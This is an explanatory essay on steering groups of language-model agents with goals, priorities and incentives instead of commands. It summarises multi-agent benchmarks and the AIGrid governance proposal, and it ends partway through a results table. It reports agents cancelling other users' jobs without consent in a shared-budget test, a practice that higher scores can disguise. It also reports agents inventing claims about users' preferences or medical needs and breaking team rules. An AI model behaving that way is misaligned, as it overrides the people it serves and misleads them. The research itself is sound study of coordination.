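# Steering independent AI agents with goals, priorities and incentives instead of commands

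## What it means to steer an agent without commanding it

Someone who needs a result from a group of independent agents can command them by telling each one what to do. They can also steer the agents by changing what they know, what they earn, which result they aim at or which work they treat as urgent, and letting each agent choose its own actions. Governments steer when they tax cigarettes, and electricity companies steer when they raise the evening price. People who run groups of AI agents now also have to choose between commanding and steering. These agents are programs built on language models, and they carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar, a code repository or a shopping cart, often alongside agents that work for somebody else.

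Computer scientists have no agreed definition of an agent. Michael Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, defines one as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, where autonomy means control over its own internal state and behaviour. A thermostat qualifies by his account, but an "object" in the programming sense, a bundle of data and procedures, does not. Once a programmer makes one of an object's procedures public, any other part of the program can run it, and the object has no control over whether it runs. An agent receives a request and decides whether to act on it. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) joke that objects do it for free, while agents do it for money. Anyone who wants help from something that can refuse needs either authority over it or a way to make helping worthwhile, and this applies to households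 and taxpayers as much as to programs.

### Signals, from the least choice to the most

The steerer is the person, institution or program that sends the signals. A command, which steering does not use, is an instruction that fixes which action a particular agent takes, such as "run this job from nine until two". A constraint, such as a spending cap, is a rule or technical check that removes some actions and leaves the rest open.

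A priority signal is a ranking or weight that determines which work comes first when the agents cannot do everything. The agents still choose how to do the work. A goal signal states the result the steerer wants from the group and leaves the means to the agents. Network engineers already use a version of this, which they call "intent". Even a network that manages itself needs an operator to supply its goals, according to the IETF's *Intent-Based Networking* (2022), a draft from the body that develops internet standards. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, the published version of the draft, complain that people use "intent" loosely and confuse it with "policy". This confusion can cause harm because many policies are constraints, and a network can respect every constraint while serving the wrong purpose.

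An incentive is a payment, price, tax or reward that changes what an action is worth to the agent. The agent can still choose any action, and it keeps its own aims. Information, such as a forecast or a list of other agents' requests, changes only what the agent believes.

Public health has a well-known scale of the same kind, the British Nuffield Council on Bioethics' "intervention ladder". *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* describes how it starts with doing nothing and giving information, moves up through tax breaks for bicycles, taxes on cigarettes and removing unhealthy food from shops, and ends with the compulsory isolation of infectious patients. A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung. The ladder has no rung for goal or priority signals, probably because a health ministry cannot give citizens a goal and expect them to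 adopt it, whereas the developer of an AI agent often can. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the ladder for counting every intervention as a loss of autonomy.

Any such ordering is rough. It assumes that the signals are moderately strong and that the agents take them seriously. The order can change when strengths differ, since a ruinous fine leaves an agent less real choice than a loose constraint does.

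### Who acts for whom

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A company that runs ten agents of its own is both their principal and their steerer, but an electricity company that raises its evening price steers the heating controllers in thousands of homes without being the principal of any of them.

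When several principals share one resource, somebody has to decide how many agents there will be and which ones may message each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the main arrangements. A coordinator is a single agent that receives everyone's requests and decides for all of them. In a peer team, each user has a separate agent, the agents can message each other, and none is in charge. A silent team is a peer team whose agents can't message each other. A coordinator largely removes the need for steering, because one agent knows all the requests and makes all the decisions.

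In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right, so driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the right. A steerer who relies on the agents' own interests should want the result to be an equilibrium, because in any other result at least one agent has a reason to change its choice.

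### Ten hours on one machine

Suppose three agents share a machine with ten free hours. Agent A can use up to 6 hours, each worth 2 to A's principal. B can use 5 hours worth 3 each, and C can use 4 hours worth 1 each. Hours can be split. Together the agents could use 15 hours, so at least one must get less than it could use. The best plan gives B 5 hours, A the other 5 and C none, for a total value of 15 + 10 = 25. The totals below count the worth of the finished work and leave out payments, which only move money from the agents to the machine's owner.

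| What the agents receive | What they do | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Command: B runs for 5 hours, A for 5, C not at all | They obey | 25 |
| Priority signal: B first, then A, then C | They obey; B takes 5 hours and A the remaining 5 | 25 |
| Goal signal: "maximise total value" | Not knowing each other's values, they may split the time equally, 3⅓ hours each | 20 |
| Incentive: a price of 1.5 per hour | A asks for 6 hours and B for 5, one more than exists | 24 to 25, depending on who gives up the extra hour |
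| Incentive: a price of 2.1 per hour | Only B buys; 5 hours stand idle | 15 |
| Constraint: the machine stops after ten hours | Whoever comes first takes what it can use | 16 to 25, depending on the order of arrival |

The command and the priority order produce the same total only if everything goes to plan. If B finishes early, after 3 hours, A gets its full 6 hours under the priority order and C gets 1, for a total of 9 + 12 + 1 = 22. Under the command, B's 2 spare hours go unused and the total is 19, unless whoever gave the command learns of the change in time to give a new one.

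The equal split is sensible when agents don't know all three values. If the steerer publishes them, agents that share the goal can work out the order B, A, C and reach 25. Agents that care only about their own principals will still ask for 15 hours, because the information only helps agents pursue aims they already have.

A price alone cannot ensure that A buys 5 hours, though prices seem like the natural remedy for agents with separate aims. If the price is above 2 per hour, A buys nothing, and if it is below 2, A asks for all 6 hours. Only a price of exactly 2 could work, but A then breaks even on every hour and has no reason to prefer 5 hours to none or to 6, so total demand may be anywhere from 5 to 11. The steerer can either hope that A picks 5 or command it to.

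Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, prove that this is a general difficulty in markets for goods that cannot be split. The lowest prices that can balance such a market always leave some buyer indifferent between options. In their worst example, each of *n* buyers values one popular good exactly as much as a good of its own. All prices are zero, and every buyer could be satisfied by taking its own good, but the prices don't stop them all from choosing the popular one. If each buyer tosses a coin, about half of them choose it. A coordinator with full knowledge of the market would solve the problem, but Hsu and colleagues reject that because it "defeats the purpose of markets". They show instead that if the buyers' valuations contain no exact coincidences of this sort, then at those lowest prices each good attracts at most one buyer too many, however the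 buyers settle their ties, which hardly matters for a good in large supply.

In the machine example, pricing too high also does more harm than pricing too low. A price that is 0.5 too low loses at most 1 of the 25 units of value, if a rule decides who gives up the extra hour, while a price that is only 0.1 too high loses 10. A steerer who is unsure what an hour is worth to A would therefore do better to set a low price and ration the hours.

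### The idea in the AIGrid proposal

The AIGrid proposal states this idea explicitly for AI agents. AIGrid is a plan for a network on which AI agents, models and services from many contributors would work together. Its *Polycentric Infrastructure for Open and Plural Internet of Intelligence* describes a vision of the network as a public commons that no single entity owns or controls. The network's governance layer, PolicyGrid, has a component called "Steerability", which, according to AIGrid's *Incentives, Steering & Accountability*, replaces direct control over actions with high-level goals and signals. It may work through policy signals, priority adjustments or goal-oriented coordination. For example, the system might signal that some kind of work is especially valuable to the network, and the agents would be free to decide whether to move resources towards it.

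Stronger tools are also available, such as an "Incentive" component that gives reliable agents a better reputation, which can bring them more tasks and a higher place in the queue for machines. An "Enforcement" component applies binding constraints. It can block an agent from sensitive resources, halt its work or prevent it from deploying a model that has failed a safety check. AIGrid's *PolicyGrid* adds "guardrails", which are hard limits on actions such as opening restricted datasets.

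In principle, steering applies to the choices the network leaves open and constraints to the ones it closes, but the two are harder to separate once the components operate together. PolicyGrid also has a monitoring component that checks whether agents' actions fit the network's goals and may restrict an agent's access to resources when they do not. An agent that ignored a goal signal might then lose the machines it needs, so the signal is at least an incentive and perhaps a constraint. Priorities count as steering when agents are told what is urgent and left to respond. In AIGrid's *System Guarantees & Operational Governance*, however, the network's own scheduler applies the ranking and makes the decision itself, so the analysis of critical infrastructure may get machine time ahead of routine data processing. AIGrid's *All components writeup* also includes a direct form of command, a "Job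 Intervention" function through which agents or governing components can halt or redirect a job midway.

All of this is a design description without experiments, so it offers no evidence on whether agents would respond to the signals, or by how much. The statement that free decisions will stay in line with the network's direction is an aspiration.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

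Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. Two agents that each want to win the same prize do not have the same goal in this sense. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules have drivers pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

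Conflict occurs when agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. More exactly, it is any outcome with an alternative that would leave one agent better off and no other agent worse off. In the GovSim test (Piatti et al., 2024), language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models of the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is cooperation where agents should not cooperate, usually at the expense of a third party. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28% after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude, though the evidence is the rise in margins, not an observed agreement.

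All three can happen at the ten-hour machine. The equal split is miscoordination. If C arrives first and keeps 4 hours that B could have used, the result is conflict as long as B can pay C, because both would gain from a trade at 2 per hour. If B can't pay, C can only lose by giving up its hours, and the low total is some other kind of problem. If the owner cuts the price whenever hours go unsold, A and B can collude by agreeing not to buy until the price falls.

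The remedies also differ. Agents with the same goal may need only to communicate, since one can announce its plan, the rest can follow, and none gains by lying or deviating. Communication helps much less with conflict, because an agent may do better by breaking its word, so a steerer will usually need incentives or constraints. More communication between agents may make collusion worse.

### The case for steering, and the doubts

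One reason to steer agents instead of commanding them is that they often know things the steerer does not, such as that B's job has finished early. Another is scale, because the steerer can send one price to a million households, but commanding them would require somebody to work out a separate action for each. Hammond and colleagues add reasons that apply even when all the agents have one principal. A single agent in charge of everything may face a problem too complex to solve, and if it breaks down, no other agent can carry on.

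Some groups of agents have no common owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes "singular governance", in which one organisation deploys every agent and picks the rules, from "open environments", which have no central authority and no common rules beyond what the public infrastructure enforces. Nobody can command all the agents in an open environment, and there may be nobody who can steer them either, because someone would still have to set the incentives and give the agents a reason to accept the priorities.

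Steering by signals raises doubts about how large the response will be in practice and how evenly it will spread. Agents that are free to ignore a signal may do so, or may respond so weakly that switching things on and off directly would have worked better. Many similar agents may also respond to one signal in the same way at the same moment. This synchronised response can replace one peak in demand with another.

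A strong response to a signal doesn't help if the signal is wrong. The price of 2.1 worked as prices should, but it left the machine idle for half its hours. Similarly, if a reward measures the wrong thing, the result may get worse as agents get better at earning it. How much must a steerer know to send a good signal, and is it less than a commander would need to know?

The remaining doubt is that nobody will take charge. Each agent can serve its own principal well while all of them wait for somebody else to give up hours. A team lead might solve this, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead is not always available in systems that arise on their own. This is perhaps the easiest doubt to test, by giving a coordinator and a peer team the same budget and requests and comparing the work that gets done.

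## Agents sharing a budget: a priority order, an adviser or a controller

Paliskara and colleagues ran this test in 77 simulated scenarios, giving the same requests in each to a coordinator, a peer team and a silent team. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba, though not every model ran in every setting. Any of these models could easily handle a single request, so a low score should mean that the agents coordinated badly, not that the work was too hard.

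The scenarios cover four settings: researchers share a budget for running language models overnight, programmers share test machines before a software release, patients compete for places in a clinic's full calendar, and groups place one food order or make one booking together. The study's researchers simulated each scenario 20 times per arrangement by default and compared the group's result with the best achievable one. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all but the three about the software release, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

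### A night with too few tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers measure each customer's usage in tokens. In one of the budget scenarios, four users want 288 million tokens of work done by nine in the morning but share a budget of 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens wanted | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 checks of a new product | 72 million | Monday's launch review depends on them, and every gap will raise a question |
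| Viktor | 10 experiments for a paper | 54 million | They should have priority, though the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine tests | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 1 build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

Paliskara and colleagues gave every job a value in line with its user's priority but hid the values from the agents, who must judge priorities from these messages alone. A team's score is the value of the jobs it finishes, divided by the value of the best set of jobs the budget could have covered. Viktor's experiments have diminishing returns. Before any weighting for priority, the first five to finish earn 8.15 of the 10 points that all ten would earn. One sensible plan is therefore to finish all of Nadia's checks and five of Viktor's experiments, which takes 72 + 27 = 99 million tokens, and to cancel everything else.

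All the jobs start by themselves within the first 25 minutes, and together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. A typical job needs 15 hours, and an unfinished job earns nothing, so someone has to stop some jobs early. Any agent can cancel any job on the system, whoever owns it, and the log records who did so.

### Larger teams, fewer agents at work

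Averaged over the 25 budget scenarios, coordinators running on Opus 5 reached 64% of the best achievable value and those on Sonnet 5 reached 32%. Peer teams reached 30% and 12%, and silent teams 7% and 2%. Sending messages evidently helps a great deal, but it closes less than half of the gap between silent teams and coordinators. The coordinator is also not a very demanding standard, since with Sonnet 5 it lost about two thirds of the achievable value.

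The coordinator beat the peer team in most scenarios with all five models. It won all 22 scenarios that had usable data with Opus 5, and between 18 and 22 of the 25 with each of the other four. The values of the jobs are somewhat arbitrary, so Paliskara and colleagues rescored the same simulations with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the order of priority. The number of wins never changed by more than two.

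Few agents in the larger teams did anything, which gives some support to the worry that nobody will take charge. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share of agents that tried to change a job fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. For GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the simulations with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night. A regression over all the simulations links the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) likewise reports that agents struggle when they must treat each other as peers with no clear hierarchy.

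Some of the fall may come from how the simulation handles turns. The agents act one at a time on a single clock, and when one chooses to wait, for up to an hour, that time also passes for the others while their jobs keep using the budget. With sixteen agents, much of the budget could be gone before some have had a chance to act. Real agents would run in parallel, so a real team of sixteen might be somewhat less passive.

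Some models did take charge by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent, which users would probably not have liked. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per simulation, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Simulations with this interference usually scored higher than simulations of the same scenario without it, so a manager who looks only at the total value of finished work could mistake it for good coordination.

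### A lead who controls and a lead who advises

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the peer teams running on the two Claude models. Each user still has a separate agent. In one version the lead is a controller, and only it can change jobs, while the other agents can look at the system and send messages. In the other, the lead is an adviser, and every agent can still change jobs. The researchers tried five sets of instructions with each kind of lead.

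All ten variants beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best achievable value. The most useful addition to the instructions was a clause telling the lead to rank work strictly by value per unit of resource and to treat giving a user nothing as a normal outcome. With that clause, both the controller and the adviser beat the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users, but not in those with sixteen. Adding two more clauses together changed the pooled score by less than one percentage point. One told the lead to release any tokens it was holding back while there was still time to use them, and the other told the agents to follow the lead's allocation without reopening the argument.

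The adviser's advice was close to a command. Each user told their own agent that the lead had "the final call" on anything affecting the shared budget and that the agent should "go with what they decide". The lead knew that the agents had these orders, but as an adviser it had no technical means to stop an agent that disobeyed. The experiment therefore suggests that a team may not need technical controls on its tools if its agents are instructed to obey. It is weak evidence about how well advice works when agents are free to reject it.

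The lead's win over the coordinator is also hard to interpret because the two had different instructions. Even in the plainest variant, the lead's instructions were to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", not to start from equal shares, and to settle on a plan within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone". An agent could reasonably take that to mean every user should get something, but the scoring penalises that kind of fairness. The lead may have won because it had a clearer objective, and the separate agents beneath it may have contributed nothing.

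The budget tests lack two arrangements that would have helped to separate these explanations: a coordinator with the lead's brief, and a peer team in which every agent had that brief and nobody was in charge. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which the researchers varied the model and the way the agents coordinated while holding prompts, tools and computing budget constant.

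The figures for Sonnet 5 also rest on much less data than planned. The researchers excluded many simulations that failed because of errors from the company serving the model. For teams of eight with an adviser, only 192 of the 800 planned Sonnet 5 simulations remained, and some scenarios had none left. If busy teams ran into more errors than quiet ones, the remaining simulations would not be typical. Opus 5 lost far fewer simulations, so the case for leads depends mainly on that model.

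### Telling the agents what comes first

The software-release setting comes closer to testing a priority signal by itself. Four programmers each have an agent that must repair a proposed change to a shared program and get it accepted before the release closes. Every change must first pass automatic checks on a test machine, and there are only one or two machines. In the hardest scenario, the only machine has 105 minutes available and the four changes need 130, so the best plan accepts three and drops the fourth.

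Anyone who read all four requests could probably guess the priority order. One change closes a security hole that the company is about to announce. Another repairs a fault that is holding up two customers' launches on Monday. A third stops files from becoming corrupted, a problem that now has to be cleaned up by hand every few days. The fourth corrects examples for a tutorial due later in the month.

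Peer teams delivered 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. Among pairs of accepted changes, the more valuable one went first 97–100% of the time with coordinators and 19–49% of the time in peer teams. A random order would give 50%. The queue is first come, first served, so a trivial change that is ready early goes in ahead of an important one that is ready later.

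Every agent in these teams already had a goal in its notes, which was to deliver the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one slip. The notes did not rank the changes, so Paliskara and colleagues tried supplying the release manager's priority order, with and without a lead. In some variants they also drew a cut line, which excluded the last change in the order from the start. The table gives the value delivered as a percentage of the best plan, first in the hardest scenario and then in the two scenarios with a second test machine.

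| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, not told the order | 79 / 98 / 100 | 79 / 99 / 100 |
| Peer team | 65 / 89 / 91 | 55 / 89 / 89 |
| Peer team told the order | 97 / 99 / 91 | 67 / 88 / 93 |
| Peer team told the order, with a cut line | 83 / 80 / 79 | 95 / 100 / 100 |
| Lead and agents told the order | 45 / 84 / 100 | 67 / 100 / 81 |
| Lead and agents told the order, with a cut line | 95 / 100 / 95 | 96 / 100 / 95 |
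| Peer team with a charter | 81 / 86 / 86 | 58 / 92 / 89 |
| Peer team with a charter and a definition of value | 100 / 96 / 92 | 59 / 95 / 100 |

The row "Peer team told the order" is the cleanest test of a priority signal in the study. The order specifies only who should give way when two changes need the machine. With Opus 5, this was enough to raise the team from 65% to 97% in the hardest scenario, well above the coordinator. The release manager had to know how four changes ranked, but didn't have to work out a timetable.

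The priority order helped Sonnet 5 much less. It reached 67% in the same scenario and needed the cut line as well. A ranking doesn't specify how many changes will fit, so the agent with the lowest-ranked change can follow the order and still delay the others by starting a check whenever the machine looks free. The cut line forbids that agent to submit its change or start a check. This is a command to one agent, though the other three can still organise their own work.

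Oddly, the same cut line made Opus 5 worse in all three scenarios. The rows with the release manager's order and the row with the definition of value are based on only four or five simulations per scenario, so one bad night can move an average by 20 points. The broad pattern that a team tends to do better when it knows the order is more trustworthy than any comparison between two neighbouring rows.

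Teams did worse with an unguided lead than with no lead. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 fell from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5 from 55% to 44%. Teams whose leads had detailed instructions on ranking by value, but not the release manager's order, still finished 2 to 25 points behind the coordinator, although the smallest of these gaps could be chance. The leads in the budget setting may therefore have succeeded less because of their authority than because each had a brief explaining what to aim for.

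The charter in the last two rows asks the agents to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value per minute of machine time, without appointing a lead or giving an order. A further rule defines the value of a change as the consequence its programmer described if it missed the release. The rule also tells the agents not to play down their own change because of something they found in the code's history. With this definition, Opus 5 teams delivered the full value of the best plan in the hardest scenario. Sonnet 5 teams stayed at 59% in that scenario but did well in the two easier ones. Apparently, a more capable model can work out the order once it has been told what to rank by, while a weaker one needs to be given the order.

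The coordinator was again at a disadvantage because nobody told it the priority order. This may matter less than it did with the lead's brief, since the coordinator already got the order almost entirely right. Its weak result of 79% in the hardest scenario may have come from trying to fit in a change that could not be finished. If so, a cut line would have helped it too.

### Urgent patients and a full calendar

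In the clinic, agents had a clear priority signal from the start but failed to act on it. Between 17 and 52 callers contact a clinic that has no free appointments. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment, and it succeeds only if it also finds the displaced patient a new time.

In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. The clinic advises testing patients on warfarin the day they start a medicine that interacts with it, but neither call is urgent without the other.

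In these scenarios, peer teams succeeded less often than coordinators with every model, at 70% against 85% for Opus 5, 45% against 60% for Sonnet 5 and 57% against 93% for GPT-5.6-sol. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message each other succeeded in 81.0% of simulations, against 69.5% of the same simulations when they could. The agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which seem to have given them much of the information they needed without distracting anyone.

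When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose relevant facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had all of those facts by its last action 57% of the time. The clinic's memo had told all the agents that same-day places go to the patients with the greatest clinical need, and that they could move a routine patient without asking permission. Opus 5 agents still tended to book the urgent patient on a later day. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

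Paliskara and colleagues got the best results by adding three standing instructions. An agent must search the day's booked appointments for one it can take before it settles for an alternative. It must act on news about a patient even when it comes from a relative. It must book the urgent patient before it does anything else that would take it away from the call. The success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators reached 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions, so it is unknown whether a coordinator given them would still do better than the agents.

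This is steering only in a loose sense. The agents still judge who is urgent, but the instructions then fix what they do and in which order, much like a command written in advance. That can work well here because the cases are similar. Each has an urgent patient, a full calendar and a routine appointment that can move. Fixed instructions would be riskier where the right response varies more.

The researchers also chose the clinic scenarios in a way that may favour central decisions, which may explain part of the coordinator's lead there. During development, they screened for scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success, to make sure the work was manageable. They did no similar screening for scenarios that suited teams.

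### Messages that arrive after the order has gone in

The last setting involves personal assistants that share a food order or a booking. Paliskara and colleagues note that several people's agents can already add to one group cart at the delivery company DoorDash. In each scenario, one user has made a particular request, and the score is how often the final order respects it.

One of these users, Darius, has coeliac disease and is having dinner with three colleagues on a company budget of $92. His notes ask the team not to buy him an expensive gluten-free main course, because two side dishes will do and he would like the others to eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90. His agent can read the notes, but another agent may control the checkout, and all the agents have about 21 minutes.

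Coordinators respected the request in 88% of simulations with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for peer teams. Across four models, someone had sent the request to the agent at the checkout in 94–99% of the simulations that ended in an order or booking, but the request had reached the text that agent was working from when it confirmed in only 47–67% of them. Messages wait until the receiving agent finishes its current turn, so an agent in the middle of a purchase can complete it before seeing the request. The order or booking matched the request 56–68% of the time when the request had arrived and 19–36% when it had not.

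The researchers tested remedies by rerunning simulations in which a Claude team had failed. Some failures were bad luck, so rerunning the simulations without changes rescued 45.5% of them for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. Giving one lead agent the sole right to check out did no better, at 47.4% and 29.4%. The lead had authority over the payment but no better knowledge of what people wanted. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% and 62.3%. When agents could also attach notes to their part of the order and had to approve it before payment, the figures rose to 78.9% and 72.0%, though the extra gain may be due to chance.

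The block on checking out is a simple constraint that, unlike the change of leadership, addresses the point where things went wrong.

Written rules also had some effect, but less reliably. The researchers reran the teams with house rules telling agents to consult everybody before ordering and not to remove another person's items without permission. The request then survived in 58% of simulations for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. These rates are not comparable with the rescue rates, which start from failures. Agents kept breaking the rules even though they could see them. Of the edits that went against a request and touched another user's items, more than nine in ten still came before any message from that user's agent.

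In 58% of Opus 5 simulations and 53% of Sonnet 5 simulations, at least one agent also made an unsupported claim about a user, such as a preference or a medical need. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that these claims caused the failures. The claims are still a concern for anyone planning to build a priority order from agents' reports, because the order would depend on the accuracy of those reports.

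Central decision-making reduces privacy, which the scores don't measure. The coordinator had access to all four colleagues' food and health notes so that it could respect Darius's request. In the peer team, each agent could open only its own user's notes, and a user who cares about privacy might prefer that arrangement even if the dinner is worse.

### How far the results carry

Paliskara and colleagues tested all of these remedies only on the two Claude models, although the models differed sharply in how they misbehaved. A lead might have less success with agents that cancel each other's jobs without asking. The researchers used language models to write the scenarios and Claude models to judge whether an agent had consented to losing a job and whether a claim was invented. They did not check those judgements against human ones. The main scores are more reliable, because a program calculated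 them from the record of the agents' actions.

Running each of the 74 benchmark scenarios once with an Opus 5 peer team takes about 3.4 billion tokens. A single pass through all the arrangements takes 5.4 billion tokens, and about 370 hours if the simulations run one after another. The tokens and time needed make it hard to add the missing comparisons, such as a coordinator with the lead's brief, or to run the most promising remedies more than five times.

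The users in the budget setting are also unusually honest. Rosa volunteers that her build can wait until Friday, and Omar says that his agent may drop any number of tests. A lead that ranks work by importance gives them little or none of the budget. If they expected to share the budget again the next night, they would have a reason to describe their work as urgent, and a priority order based on their descriptions would then favour whoever exaggerated most. Each simulation lasts one night and the users' opening messages are fixed, so the users can't learn to exaggerate.

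## Swarms of language-model agents given only a shared goal

In Paliskara and colleagues' tests, the agents served different users whose requests competed. Someone who owns all the agents can instead give them one goal and let them divide the work. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic did this with groups of up to 80 Claude agents. The agents could exchange messages on a forum and often had few instructions about who should do what.

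### Searching for flaws

One task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. They could post on the forum and had to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a section of code the researchers had assigned.

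With the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, though it slightly understates the swarm's rate because the 27 million tokens include those used outside the core code.

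Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from letting its agents choose where to search. They could move to wherever flaws were easiest to find, and they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a security team would gain from running both. The forum's contribution is less clear, because Anthropic did not test separate agents that could search anywhere. Such agents might have found the flaws outside the core code just as well. The model also made a large difference, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

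### Building a game together

Anthropic's next task was less forgiving than finding security flaws, where an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. The open prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. A second prompt listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, which replaces steering with command.

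The games were bad under all three prompts. They did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference, but if every game is poor, any benefit from better organisation would be hard to detect. Anthropic also averaged its two measures of teamwork over the three prompts, so we can't tell from those averages whether a CEO helped the agents to combine their work.

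The models did score differently on these measures. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as "pull requests", which somebody can then merge into the main version. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files where the agent itself wrote a larger share. An agent scores zero on this measure if nobody else writes in its files.

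In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. A manager who looked only at merge rates could not tell whether agents were coordinating well or avoiding each other.

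### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two compatible features to one program, which usually means changing overlapping code. Each agent in a pair sees the description of one feature and can message its partner. The pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

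In January 2026, pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting changes but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

Those results are out of date. In May 2026 the benchmark's reports site, CooperBench (2026), listed GPT-5.5 scores of 51% for pairs, 56% for one agent, and 61% for a team with a lead, a shared task list and shared notes. These pairs also had a shared code repository, which probably explains part of the rise. On 50 tasks, CooperBench found that pairs with messaging alone passed 13, one agent passed 24 and pairs with a repository passed 28. In another small CooperBench comparison, adding a task list raised the pass rate of pairs from 42% to 50%.

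Agents that share a repository can also copy each other too much. In 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, because each had copied the other's work until only one of the two features survived. Teams with a lead never did this. The lead joined the two pieces itself, which typically took over two minutes after the other agent had finished.

Agents can work as peers without a lead if they have binding rules. In Du, Zhang and colleagues' *Relic* (2026), agents propose rules after recurring problems, and the software that runs the team enforces the ones they adopt, for instance by blocking a change until someone has reviewed it. On 47 CooperBench tasks, all run with Claude Opus 4.6, pairs using Relic passed 28, single agents passed 26 and ordinary pairs passed 13. Du and colleagues also tested rules from an earlier project on newly formed teams, which passed 25.4%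 of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. They excluded 183 of the full benchmark's 652 tasks as broken before scoring it, so the older scores probably understate what agents could do.

Warning agents about a conflict may not help much if they have already started work. In nine scripted scenarios in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), warnings reduced merge conflicts only from 13 to 12, because they always came too late. A planner that scheduled the work in advance eliminated the conflicts. But scheduling is a form of command, and it requires someone to know beforehand which tasks will conflict.

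### Central and peer coordination on an equal budget

A team may beat a single agent simply because it does more computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. In its centralised teams, an "orchestrator" splits up the task, hands out the parts and checks the results. In teams of peers, the agents debate until they reach a consensus. Independent agents exchange no messages, and a program joins their answers without checking them.

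The table gives average success rates for five of the six kinds of task.

| Task | One agent | Central team | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
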